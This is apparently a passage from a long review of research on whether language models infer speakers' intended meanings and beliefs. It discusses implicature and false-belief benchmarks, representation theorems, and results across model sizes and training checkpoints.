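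Contradictions are improbable continuations under any theory, so they could have produced part of the result. When Merrill and colleagues left them out, the reversed pattern remained, but the link with loss weakened in some cases. They also tested particular constructions using sets of simple sentence pairs. Pairs that depended on "and" or "or" followed the original theory, and pairs about numbers mostly did too, while pairs with passives or quantifiers like "all" and "some" followed the reversed pattern. The reversed test may also partly detect shared wording, because an entailed sentence often reuses words from the first sentence, which makes it easier to predict. Merrill and colleagues checked that sentence length did not explain their results, but that check doesn't rule out an effect of shared wording.

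They attribute this to people being much more redundant than the theory assumes. They took runs of six consecutive sentences and used two classifiers, followed by a manual check, to find cases where the first five entailed the sixth. This happened in 0.24% of runs from Wikipedia, 0.27% from books, 0.38% from Reuters news, 0.50% from Yelp reviews, 0.82% from Yahoo answers and 1.88% from another collection of news articles. An ideal speaker who could have used a sentence of the same length to convey 10 nats of new information should choose the redundant one at most once in about 22,000 times. (The paper rounds this to one in 100,000.) Even using the 22,000 figure, people write entailed sentences roughly 50 to 400 times as often as an ideal speaker would.

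About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something for emphasis or a similar reason, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. One Yelp reviewer spent several sentences on what was wrong with a restaurant's oysters and then said the oysters were disappointing.

Merrill and colleagues tried to build each habit into the theory. Speakers might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. For such speakers, a version of the test that repeats the first sentence several times should work with its original sign, but it still came out reversed. Explanations seem more promising. A good explanation $x$ may make its conclusion $y$ easier to express or take in, lowering its cost by some amount $\Delta(x,y)$. The score then becomes

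$$\hat{E}(x,y) = E(x,y) + \Delta(x,y) - \Delta(y,y)$$

where $E(x,y)$ is the score the original theory predicts. If explanations lower costs enough, entailed sentences will score higher than others, because the sentences before them often explain them. This would account for the oysters, but it doesn't predict that "and" and "or" should behave differently. Merrill and colleagues also accept that the models might simply be misestimating the probabilities. Language models are prone to copying, which could make them overestimate how often people say the same thing twice.

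If the redundancy explanation is right, the models learned how people actually write, including habits that Grice's theory of conversation leaves out. Testing a model's grasp of intent by checking whether it follows Grice's principles may therefore give the wrong answer, because the model could be departing from them in the same ways people do.

Redundancy can be evidence of intent. Another Yelp reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was not an orange but a lemon. The addition gives no new information about the fruit. Merrill and colleagues suggest that readers may infer from it that the reviewer is expressing frustration, which a speaker whose only goal is to inform would never do.

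### Recovering hidden concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask when next-token prediction leads a model to represent the hidden causes of a text, which they call concepts. Examples include the topic, the sentiment and the speaker's intent, which they note may not show in the wording. They model text as a mixture like the one over goals, where $c$ is a complete combination of concept values, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. The important difference is that once $c$ is known, the earlier words have no further effect on the next token. The concepts therefore have to cover everything that affects the next token, including grammar and which half of someone's name the writer has just typed.

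Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the vector $f(x)$ that a model computes just before its output is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

The square brackets contain the log-probability of each combination of concepts given the text, and $A$ and $b$ are the same for all texts. If this is right, it helps explain why simple probes can often read a property from a model's activations, and why adding a fixed direction to those activations can change the property, as it did for skill in Karvonen's chess models.

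The proof assumes that training has reached the true next-token probabilities and that the model's token vectors are varied enough, which they almost always are. Two further conditions limit how much the choice of next token can affect the odds on the concepts. Finally, the text must leave almost no doubt about what the concepts are. This condition is the main obstacle for intent. A furious letter of complaint may meet it, but "I have to work" leaves some doubt about whether Ben is coming and a great deal about his reason if he isn't.

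There is another limitation, which follows from how models compute their output. If $g(y)$ is the vector for token $y$, then for any two tokens

$$\log\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

When the token vectors are varied enough, these equations determine $f(x)$ completely. Two texts with the same next-token probabilities then have the same final vector, even if their writers want different things and this will affect the text ten words later. The theorem doesn't cover the model's earlier layers, which may still represent the difference.

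The experiments by Liu and colleagues also tested nothing close to intent. On simulated data, linear classifiers identified the hidden concepts more accurately when there was more observed data to infer them from. On real models, including Pythia and Llama 2, they used 27 simple contrasts between words, none of them about goals. For each contrast, the direction a probe learned matched the average difference between the paired words, but not the differences for other contrasts. Some of this agreement is automatic, because they trained the probes on the same pairs. They note that it is very hard to write sentences that differ in only one concept, which would be a particular problem for goals.

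*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a related result that describes a model's representation as a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. This would suit goals better, since a researcher usually wants to know about one goal, not every combination of goal, topic and tense. The paper's examples are again concepts such as tense, sentiment and topic.

### Models that predict almost equally well

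Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to a model that predicts perfectly. Its conclusion is not guaranteed to hold, even roughly, for a model that predicts almost perfectly.

If two models have exactly the same output probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, their final representations are the same up to a linear transformation. A linear probe for one model could then be converted into a probe for the other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that if the probabilities differ at all, the representations can be far from linearly related, however small the KL divergence.

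The construction makes a second model from the first by shuffling its token vectors, then moving the vector for each text so that the text keeps the same most likely next token. Making the token vectors longer brings the probability of that token close to 1 in both models, so their predictions become almost identical. But the models still rank the very unlikely tokens differently. This difference barely affects the KL divergence, although the internal vectors depend on it. So two models can both have almost no loss on data with one right answer per input and still have very different representations.

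Ordinary text rarely has only one right next word. After "I have to work", several words are reasonable, and a good model has to divide the probability between them. The proof therefore removes a guarantee but doesn't show that good language models actually differ this much. Nielsen and colleagues found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. On artificial data, though, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large models may learn similar representations in practice for reasons that have little to do with the loss.

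Two later papers support the same conclusion. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an example of two models with a KL divergence of about 0.002 between them and identical vectors for the input, but dissimilar vectors for the possible outputs. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfect next-token predictor can have internal states that vary in ways its output layer ignores, and this variation doesn't affect the loss. So a probe that finds a writer's goal in one model may have no counterpart in another model with the same loss.

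### The limit set by missing context

The theorem that deals most directly with intended meaning is a negative one. Cheng and Cotterell consider a listener who has only the utterance $U$ and has to choose between a finite number $|\mathcal{M}|$ of meanings. Let $P$ be the probability of choosing the one the speaker intended. Then

$$P \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(P)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

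$H(M \mid U)$ is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener knows the utterance, and $H_2(P)$ is the uncertainty about whether the listener's choice is right. Suppose someone says "It's cold in here" and is equally likely to mean any of four things: close the window, lend me your jumper, let's leave, or simply that it is cold. The remaining uncertainty is 2 bits, and the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing.

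Cheng and Cotterell divide the uncertainty into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is what would still be unclear to a listener who knew the whole context $C$, which they assume is usually small. The second is what only the context can settle, such as the fact that the window is open and the speaker is looking at it. In their test on Chinese subtitles, the estimated maximum was about 93%, compared with 85% for the simple guessing rule. The models they tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and they think larger ones might get closer to the maximum.

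The limit applies to any representation of the utterance, including one from a model with unlimited training data. A model that can also read the earlier conversation still can't recover what neither the message nor the rest of the text reveals. Lower loss may bring a model closer to the limit for the text it has, but only more information about the situation can raise that limit.

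## Tests of implied meaning across model sizes and training stages

Ben's excuse resembles a test item from a published collection of implicatures, in which Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he answers, "I have to work". Researchers have tested models of many sizes on items like this, before and after post-training. Two studies that looked closely at base models seem to contradict each other.

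### Yes-or-no implicatures

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, turned each of 600 of these exchanges into two versions, one ending in "which means no" and the other in "which means yes". A model gets an item right if it assigns the correct version a higher probability. Since only the last word differs, the test compares the probabilities of "no" and "yes" as the next token, so it works on a base model without requiring it to compose an answer. Guessing scores 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

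With no examples in the prompt, the base models scored between 51.3% (a version of GPT-2) and 61.0% (Meta's OPT-13B). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57.7%. Further training didn't help when it used conversations (BlenderBot scored 53.4%) or standard language tasks with one instruction per dataset (the best score was 60.8%). Models tuned on data in which every example has its own instruction did far better. Most of OpenAI's scored just over 70%, and GPT-4 scored 81.8%, or 86.5% when the prompt included five examples with the reasoning written out. Ruis and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding, and that varied instructions were important for it.

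OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its models, so the cleanest comparison is between two 52-billion-parameter models from Cohere that differ only in instruction tuning. With no examples, the tuned model scored slightly higher, 60.2% to 58.5%, but with five examples it led 75.4% to 65.1%. GPT-3 also improved with examples, reaching 68.7% with five.

A handful of examples probably doesn't teach a model to understand implicature. Ruis and colleagues repeated the test on Cohere's tuned model and one of OpenAI's with random answers attached to the examples, and accuracy did not fall. The examples must mainly have shown the models what form the answer should take, which could make a large difference to accuracy. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.4 and "yes" 0.5 after a refusal, but 0.1 and 0.8 after an acceptance. Its probabilities distinguish refusals from acceptances perfectly,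 but "yes" is always more likely, so it gets every refusal wrong. The low scores of base models may therefore partly reflect a bias towards one word. Ruis and colleagues didn't try random answers on base models, so we don't know how much of GPT-3's gain came from correcting such a bias.

Ruis and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes with model size. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose significantly only in a series of tuned OpenAI models, from 56.5% for the smallest to 72.3% for the largest. With examples, some base models also improved with size, though more slowly than the tuned ones. They extended the trends in a straight line and estimated that GPT-3 would match people at 642 billion parameters and Cohere's tuned model at 125 billion. A straight line is probably too optimistic, because loss falls by a similar proportion with each doubling of size, not with each extra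 billion parameters. GPT-3's improvement is about 1.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, it would need around 12 more doublings to match people, or hundreds of trillions of parameters.

Performance also varied with the kind of implicature. Some implicatures need almost no context. For example, answering "Some" to "You know all these people?" nearly always means "not all". Others depend on the situation, such as "I've gotta get up early" in reply to an offer of a nightcap. Models often did worse on the ones that depend on context, as people did. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's tuned model came mostly from the easier items, which need little context.

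A high score shows only that a model can identify an implied meaning. Ruis and colleagues quote an OpenAI model that was asked, "Have you seen my phone?" and replied that it had. Someone who understood why people ask this would have said where the phone was.

### Explaining a speaker's choice of words

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) thought a yes-or-no test was too crude, so they built a dataset called AltPrag. Each item has a short scenario, a remark and two possible replies with similar meanings but different social effects. For example, one colleague asks another on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" The other could reply, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model must explain the intention behind one of the replies and why a speaker might prefer it to the other.

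GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers checked 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. Swapping the two replies in each item doubled the number to 1,300. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, then compared each model's explanation with the reference and scored it out of ten.

The study covered ten models, or 22 counting each training stage separately. Six came in three versions: base, fine-tuned on demonstrations, and further trained on preferences. The other four, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, were base models only. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and the preference-trained versions generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared pairs of explanations directly. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the more heavily trained version.

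| Model | Fine-tuned against base | Preference-trained against fine-tuned | Preference-trained against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4 | 76.9 | 90.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6 | 55.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |

Unexpectedly, the OLMo-2-32B base model beat its fine-tuned version 56.7% to 43.2%. Fine-tuning also helped the largest Llama model less than the smaller one. Perhaps a large base model already explains these replies about as well as the demonstrations do, so training it to imitate them improves its answers little and can even make them worse. Fine-tuning probably did not destroy the 32B model's understanding, because the next training stage produced a version that won 92.3% of its comparisons with the fine-tuned one.

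### Why the two studies disagree

Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already have a good deal of pragmatic competence, nearly the opposite of what Ruis and colleagues concluded. Several differences in method could explain the disagreement.

Yu and colleagues gave base models more help. Their prompt was designed to get coherent answers from base models and includes an introduction and sample answers. They describe the test as having no examples, and the prompt has none from the task itself, but the sample answers still cue a base model to answer a question. They also left incoherent answers out of the averages, which makes sense for measuring understanding but excludes some of the base models' worst failures.

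A score of 6 out of 10 is also hard to interpret. A yes-or-no test has a known chance level, but nobody knows what a vague, sensible-sounding paragraph would score on AltPrag, and Yu and colleagues report no score for people. They did compare the scores GPT-4.1 gave with human ratings of 50 answers from each training stage. The correlation was about 0.85 for base and fine-tuned models but only 0.65 for preference-trained models, so the scores of preference-trained models, which were the highest, are also the least certain.

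A model can also score well on some AltPrag items without noticing an implied meaning. In one, a teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The principal's possible replies include, "I think she will fit right in with some guidance." The base version of Llama 3.1 70B explained that this reply expresses optimism about the girl's potential, and GPT-4.1 gave the explanation 10 out of 10. But the scenario comes from an older test, in which the teacher's remark is ironic and means that the girl is not very clever. Neither the model's answer nor the reference answer mentions this. GPT-4o, which wrote the reference answer, also failed the original question with every prompt that Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tried in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*. They thought the question might be difficult for people as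 well.

These problems make AltPrag weak evidence about how well base models infer intent, but they don't explain the disagreement. Yu and colleagues also ran Ruis and colleagues' test, without examples, on newer base models. OLMo-2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters, 70.5% with 13 billion and 75.5% with 32 billion. Qwen3 scored 63.8% with 0.6 billion, 67.3% with 1.7 billion and 69.5% with 4 billion. Even the smallest model, with about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, beat GPT-3's score of 57.7%.

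The best explanation is therefore that the base models themselves changed between 2022 and 2025. Ruis and colleagues were right about the models they tested, but their result doesn't hold for base models in general. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since 71.7% is far above chance but far below the human average.

The reason for the newer models' higher scores is less clear. GPT-3 scored 68.7% with five examples, only three points below OLMo-2-7B's score with none. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing what kind of word should follow "which means", rather than from working out what Juan meant. The items and their answers have also been public for years, so some may be in the newer models' training text.

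Yu and colleagues attribute better AltPrag scores to more training text. Their main evidence is that Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.48, while OLMo-2-7B, trained on 4 trillion, averaged 6.13. But these models come from different developers and differ in much more than the amount of text. On Ruis and colleagues' test, OLMo-2-7B scored higher, 71.7% to 67.3%. The Qwen model doesn't clearly have lower loss either. The scaling formula, with the constants Hoffmann's group fitted in 2022, predicts a loss of about 2.05 nats per token for a model of its size and training, and 1.99 for the OLMo model. The formula assumes that both learned from the same kind of text, which they didn't. If Qwen3-1.7B is better at explaining replies, the content of its training text is at least as likely a reason as the quantity.

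Comparisons within a family are more convincing because the training text stays the same. The Qwen3 base models improved with size on both tests, and Llama 3.1 70B won 66% of its AltPrag comparisons with the 8B version. A larger model trained on the same text almost certainly has lower loss, so these results are consistent with a link between lower loss and better inference of implied meaning. But they don't separate the effect of loss from that of capacity, and neither study reports loss. The OLMo-2 models are a weaker comparison because the larger ones also trained on more text. The 13B model scored slightly lower than the 7B model, but that difference could easily be chance, since a score near 70% on 600 items has a standard error of almost two points.

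### Types of non-literal language

Both studies combine many kinds of implied meaning in a single score. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven kinds of language understanding separately and compared the models with 374 people. In an item about indirect requests, a wife points at a full bag of garbage as her husband is leaving and asks, "Are you going out?" The right answer is that she wants him to take it out. One wrong answer is the literal reading, that she wants to know his plans, and the others merely sound related to the story.

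The test labels wrong answers by type, so it shows how models fail as well as how often. The smallest models chose at random. Somewhat larger ones preferred the literal answer, and the largest usually chose the intended meaning, with the literal answer as their most common mistake. People also made mostly literal mistakes. So models seem to become good at literal meaning before intended meaning. This fits the earlier argument that models learn subtle intent late because it contributes little to loss.

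Accuracy rose sharply above a billion parameters, but every model above that size had also had instruction tuning or training on human feedback, so the rise is almost no evidence about the effect of pretraining alone. The only base model in the study was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and it performed at chance.

Models did worst on humor, irony and remarks that break a conversational rule to make a point. In one test item with such a remark, Leslie asks Jane who she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." Hu and colleagues suggest that prediction might teach some kinds of meaning more easily than others because the text that follows a remark can show what the speaker wanted. For example, after a character says "It's cold in here," a story may say that someone closed the window. Writers rarely explain irony in this way, but they rarely explain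 white lies either, and those weren't among the models' worst categories, so this can't be the whole reason.

Two further experiments tested which cues the models used. When Hu and colleagues removed the story and left only the remark, accuracy fell most on irony, both for the three best models and for people. This suggests the models used the story, which is the only sign that the father who says "Oh, it is so pleasant here" has children fighting in the back seat. But when the researchers scrambled the words in the story, the models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. A word like "fighting" may be enough to identify the irony without any idea of what the father is thinking. These experiments don't establish whether the models track mental states, though *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning are linked inside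 language models.

### Recent models and the remaining gaps

On the older tests of pragmatics, the best recent models no longer score well below people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that models' pragmatic scores are well below those of people, but it relies on a source from 2024.

How much of its ability a model shows depends on the prompt. On five of Hu and colleagues' categories, Sato and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 84.2% when it had to answer immediately, 87.7% when it reasoned step by step, and 94.0% when the prompt also summarized Grice's theory. On irony alone, the scores were 69%, 86%, and 92%. Even naming a made-up theory, in which the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing, raised the overall score to 90.0%, so the model didn't need to learn anything about irony from the prompt. Much smaller models gained less.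 Qwen2.5-7B scored 40% on irony when it answered immediately and 55% with the summary of Grice.

In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) report the most recent results on both older tests, from eight post-trained models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's lighter and faster line of models, averaged 97.5% on Hu and colleagues' categories, including 97.3% on irony and 96.7% on indirect requests. On the full set of 718 implicatures from which Ruis and colleagues drew their 600, it scored 85.8%, about the same as people had scored. Its built-in reasoning was switched off or kept to a minimum.

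Other recent models scored much lower on the implicatures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.8% and Llama 3.3 70B 64.9%, both below the 75.1% of a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters. They also scored below the OLMo-2-7B base model in Yu and colleagues' experiment. That probably reflects how the tests were run as much as the models' understanding. Cao and colleagues asked models to write which of two interpretations they chose, while a base model only has to give one word a higher probability than another. Asking the models to reason first raised their implicature scores by an average of 4.5 points.

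Cao and colleagues also wrote harder questions about dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, with the characters' names changed. Ten native English speakers answered the same questions. These are the percentages correct:

| | Humor | Irony | Broken conversational rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 |
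| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 |

Gemini's lead over people is somewhat uncertain because there were only 20 questions of each type. Gemini may also have seen the answers to the humor questions in training, since they were the punchlines from the original script. The other models' scores are better evidence of how much harder real dialogue is. Llama 3.3 70B got 65% of the irony questions right on the short, purpose-written scenarios but only 48% on the sitcom. Together, the eight models also made a larger share of literal mistakes than people did.

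The gap between strong models and people is clearer when the wording stays the same and only the situation changes. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) puts the same question into different scenes. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father asks his daughter while she is playing a game, but an admission of not having done it when a panicked student asks classmates. On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of items, since Arai and Ren deliberately included many on which people disagreed with the answer GPT-4o had written, and other models may share GPT-4o's tendencies.

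These models often read too much into a remark rather than too little. In one scene, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but the model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren found that models tended to focus on a single detail and infer more hostility or regret than the scene supported. Besides learning that remarks often have implied meanings, a model has to learn when they don't. The gap between models and people may already have narrowed, but published scores on these tests are hard to find for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

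Performance also depends on the language. *VakyArth* (2026), a test in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, found that models of up to 111 billion parameters still tended to interpret text literally. In Cao and colleagues' study, the four models from American developers averaged 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese, while the four from Chinese developers averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues suggest that the mix of languages in pretraining may be responsible, since only about 8% of Llama 3's training text was multilingual. If so, a model infers implied meaning best in the languages it was trained on most, and its loss on Chinese conversation would show how well it understands Chinese speakers better than its average loss on all text would.

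## Tests of false-belief reasoning across models and training checkpoints

Working out what someone wants often depends on knowing what they believe. Most early tests of theory of mind in language models were about beliefs, and researchers soon disputed the results. In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's models newly written false-belief tasks. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) report in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* that the original GPT-3 got 40% right, a version tuned to follow instructions got 70% and GPT-4 got 95%, while seven-year-olds typically get about 90%. The same year, Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories, such as making a container transparent so the character could see inside, and a model that had scored 90% began to fail. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested 15 models on six tasks and found that changes of this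 kind could make all of them fail. Ullman argued that outlying failures should count for more than a high average, but he hadn't tested his altered stories on people. Every model that did well had also been through post-training, so these studies provide little evidence about what pretraining contributes.

### One passage and its score

Three studies from 2026 use open-weight models and the same 192 passages, which makes their results unusually easy to compare. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) give an example about a party in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. David and Marta buy wine, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home and wants to serve the wine. The passage stops at "David thinks the wine is in the", and the correct next word is "garage".

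In a matching version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so the right word is "fridge". Two other versions end with "David goes to get the wine from the", which tests the same belief without mentioning it. Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions. The versions also vary the order of the two locations, so a model can't do well by always choosing the one mentioned last.

The score compares the probabilities of the two words:

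$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{garage}) - \log p(\text{fridge})$$

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the log odds of "garage" over "fridge" are $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The log odds should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model that always prefers the same location gets half the passages right.

As in the yes-or-no implicature test, such a model's probabilities may still depend on the relevant information, here what David saw. Trott and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model's log odds shifted reliably between the two conditions, and they call a model "sensitive" to the character's knowledge if they did.

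### Larger models do better, but not on every passage

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models from five families, some of them base models and some post-trained. Fourteen were sensitive to whether the character knew where the object was. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and versions of OLMo 2 13B scored highest, at 74.5%. People scored 82.7%, after the original experiment excluded 513 of its 1,156 participants for misremembering where the object had been at the start or the end. Jones and colleagues, who used the same human data, acknowledge that such exclusions could inflate human scores.

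Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the number of training tokens nor instruction tuning had a significant separate effect. The size trend is loose, though. Seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, were all sensitive, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat OLMo 2 13B. The trend also appears in base models alone. On the same passages, Jones and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest of four base versions of GPT-3 to about 60% for the largest.

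Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, analyzed false-belief and true-belief cases separately. Across 17 models, larger models were more accurate when the character had missed the move but less accurate when the character had seen it. An overall score hides this difference because it combines the two conditions. For the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, accuracy also depended heavily on the last few words of the passage. The table gives the percentage correct over all 12 stories, with the main character called David throughout.

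| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David missed the move, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| David missed the move, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| David saw the move, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| David saw the move, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |

The 13B model scores very well on false beliefs in the top row, but it also names the garage 81% of the time when David has just watched the wine being moved out of it and the passage ends with "thinks". A crude rule would produce similar results: name the old location after "thinks" and the current one after "goes to get". A model that followed this rule perfectly would score 100% in the first and last rows and 0% in the middle two, or 50% overall, without representing anybody's beliefs.

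The rule doesn't explain all of the results. To remove its effect, one can hold the ending fixed and measure how much more often a model names the old location when David missed the move than when he saw it. For "goes to get", the difference is 2 percentage points for the 1B model, 4 for the 7B, 44 for the 13B and 58 for the 32B. For "thinks", it is 4, 25, 13 and 33. Averaged over both endings, the difference grows with each increase in model size, from 3 points to 46, compared with about 65 for people. Larger OLMo 2 models therefore take more account of what David saw. Their scores on true beliefs fall mostly because they increasingly prefer the old location after "thinks", which partly cancels the benefit.

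The ranking of neighbouring sizes is less certain. In these figures, the 32B model averages 73% and the 13B model 64%, but Trott and colleagues scored the 13B model highest. The results may differ because the two teams calculated word probabilities slightly differently and tested OLMo 2 at different points in its training.

### What "thinks" suggests

A narrator who knows that the wine is in the fridge, and that David knows it too, would normally say that David knows where it is. Saying that he "thinks" it is in the fridge hints that he is wrong. Linguists call this an anti-presupposition. It works much like an implicature, because the listener infers something from the speaker's choice of a weaker word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that writers often use "think" when a character's view differs from the facts, and that models learn this association from the text.

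Trott and colleagues found that people, too, were more likely to name the old location after "thinks", and the size of this effect fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. What the character had seen affected people's answers more than any model's. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for people's reaction to "thinks", but that these models do not account for how strongly people respond to a character's knowledge. The models were also trained on orders of magnitude more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

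The association can help a model predict text, which is what pretraining rewards. A story that says David watched the wine go into the fridge, and then continues "David thinks the wine is in the", is odd, and a real writer who wrote it might well be setting up a twist. A model that expects "garage" could therefore be predicting quite well what a writer would put next while failing a test of what David believes.

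To test whether the association drives the models' answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B. They took pairs of passages that differed only in their endings and subtracted the activations for "goes to get" from those for "thinks". They call the average difference a think vector, which they could add to the model's activations or subtract from them. For each story, they calculated the vector from the other 11 stories, so that it couldn't contain information about the story itself.

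Adding the vector to passages ending in "goes to get" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had seen it. Subtracting it did the opposite. On passages that already said "thinks", subtracting it improved answers about true beliefs and worsened answers about false ones. Unexpectedly, adding it to false-belief passages that said "thinks" also lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model was already close to its best there and the addition disrupted it. Overall, adding the vector moved answers towards the old location, whether or not the character believed the object was there. This is good evidence that the wording causes much of the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the model also represents the belief, which other researchers have studied with probes.

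Post-training changed the balance between true-belief and false-belief accuracy but did not remove the problem. Across the 17 models, instruction-tuned versions did better than base models on false-belief passages ending in "goes to get". Versions trained for reasoning did worse on those passages than their overall improvement would suggest, and they also lost accuracy on true beliefs. But the test measures next-word probability, so these models could not write out any reasoning before answering.

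### When the ability appears in training

OLMo 2 learned grammar long before it learned to deal with false beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the 7B model's checkpoints on a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena, and its score passed 80% within 25 billion tokens. It took at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the belief passages, and its scores kept fluctuating afterwards. This fits the earlier argument that models learn late what contributes little to loss. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data and didn't find the passages, so the model hadn't memorized them. It may well have seen many similar stories, though, because the plot closely follows a well-known psychological test.

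*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared false-belief reasoning in three sizes of OLMo 2 and the older Pythia family. The Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, even at 12 billion parameters. The 1B OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, although it had seen 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. Size helped significantly more when a model had seen more text.

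This qualifies the earlier finding that token count has no effect of its own. Trott and colleagues compared finished models and asked whether more tokens help on average across model sizes. If small models can't use the extra text, that average can miss a benefit to larger ones. The Pythia models had seen 299 billion tokens, about as many as OLMo 2 7B needed before it stayed above chance, so their training may have ended too early. But the two families also trained on different text, which could explain some of the gap.

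Rivière and colleagues don't report loss, but the scaling formula gives a rough estimate. With the constants that Hoffmann's group fitted, it predicts about 1.95 nats per token for OLMo 2 13B, 1.99 for OLMo 2 7B, 2.09 for Pythia 12B, and more than 2.1 for both Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 1B. The two models that improved have the lowest predicted loss. Neither size nor the amount of training text alone separates them from the others, since Pythia 12B is larger than OLMo 2 7B, and OLMo 2 1B trained on about as much text as the 7B model. This supports the idea that loss matters and is compatible with a threshold in loss. But the formula assumes that all the models trained on the same kind of text, and five models are far too few to establish a threshold.

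Some of the late improvement may also be a change of bias. Near the end of the 13B model's pretraining, its accuracy suddenly rose on false beliefs after "goes to get" and fell on true beliefs after "thinks". In both cases, the model became more likely to name the old location. A researcher who tested only false beliefs would have seen a new ability and missed the drop in accuracy on true beliefs.

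### Facts about the scene, and a character who knows everything

To predict where David will look, a reader has to follow what happened to the wine. Rivière and colleagues tested this ability separately by asking where the object was at the start and at the end, who first put it in its place, and who moved it. OLMo 2 13B mostly learned to answer these questions before it improved on questions about beliefs, and it answered most of them more accurately than the belief questions. That order makes sense if belief tracking builds on a record of events.

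The exception was who had put the object in its first location. In the wine story that is David, but the model consistently favoured Marta throughout pretraining. This is surprising because the model predicts David's belief best, and someone who answers "garage" because David left the wine there should also know who left it.

Rivière and colleagues then replaced David's name in the last sentence with Marta's. Marta moved the wine from the garage to the fridge herself, so she always knows where it is. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B still gave "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". The only other model to make this error was the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters. OLMo 2 13B also favored "garage" more strongly when David had missed the move, as if Marta shared his false belief. The word "thinks" affected its log odds more than twice as much as what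 David knew.

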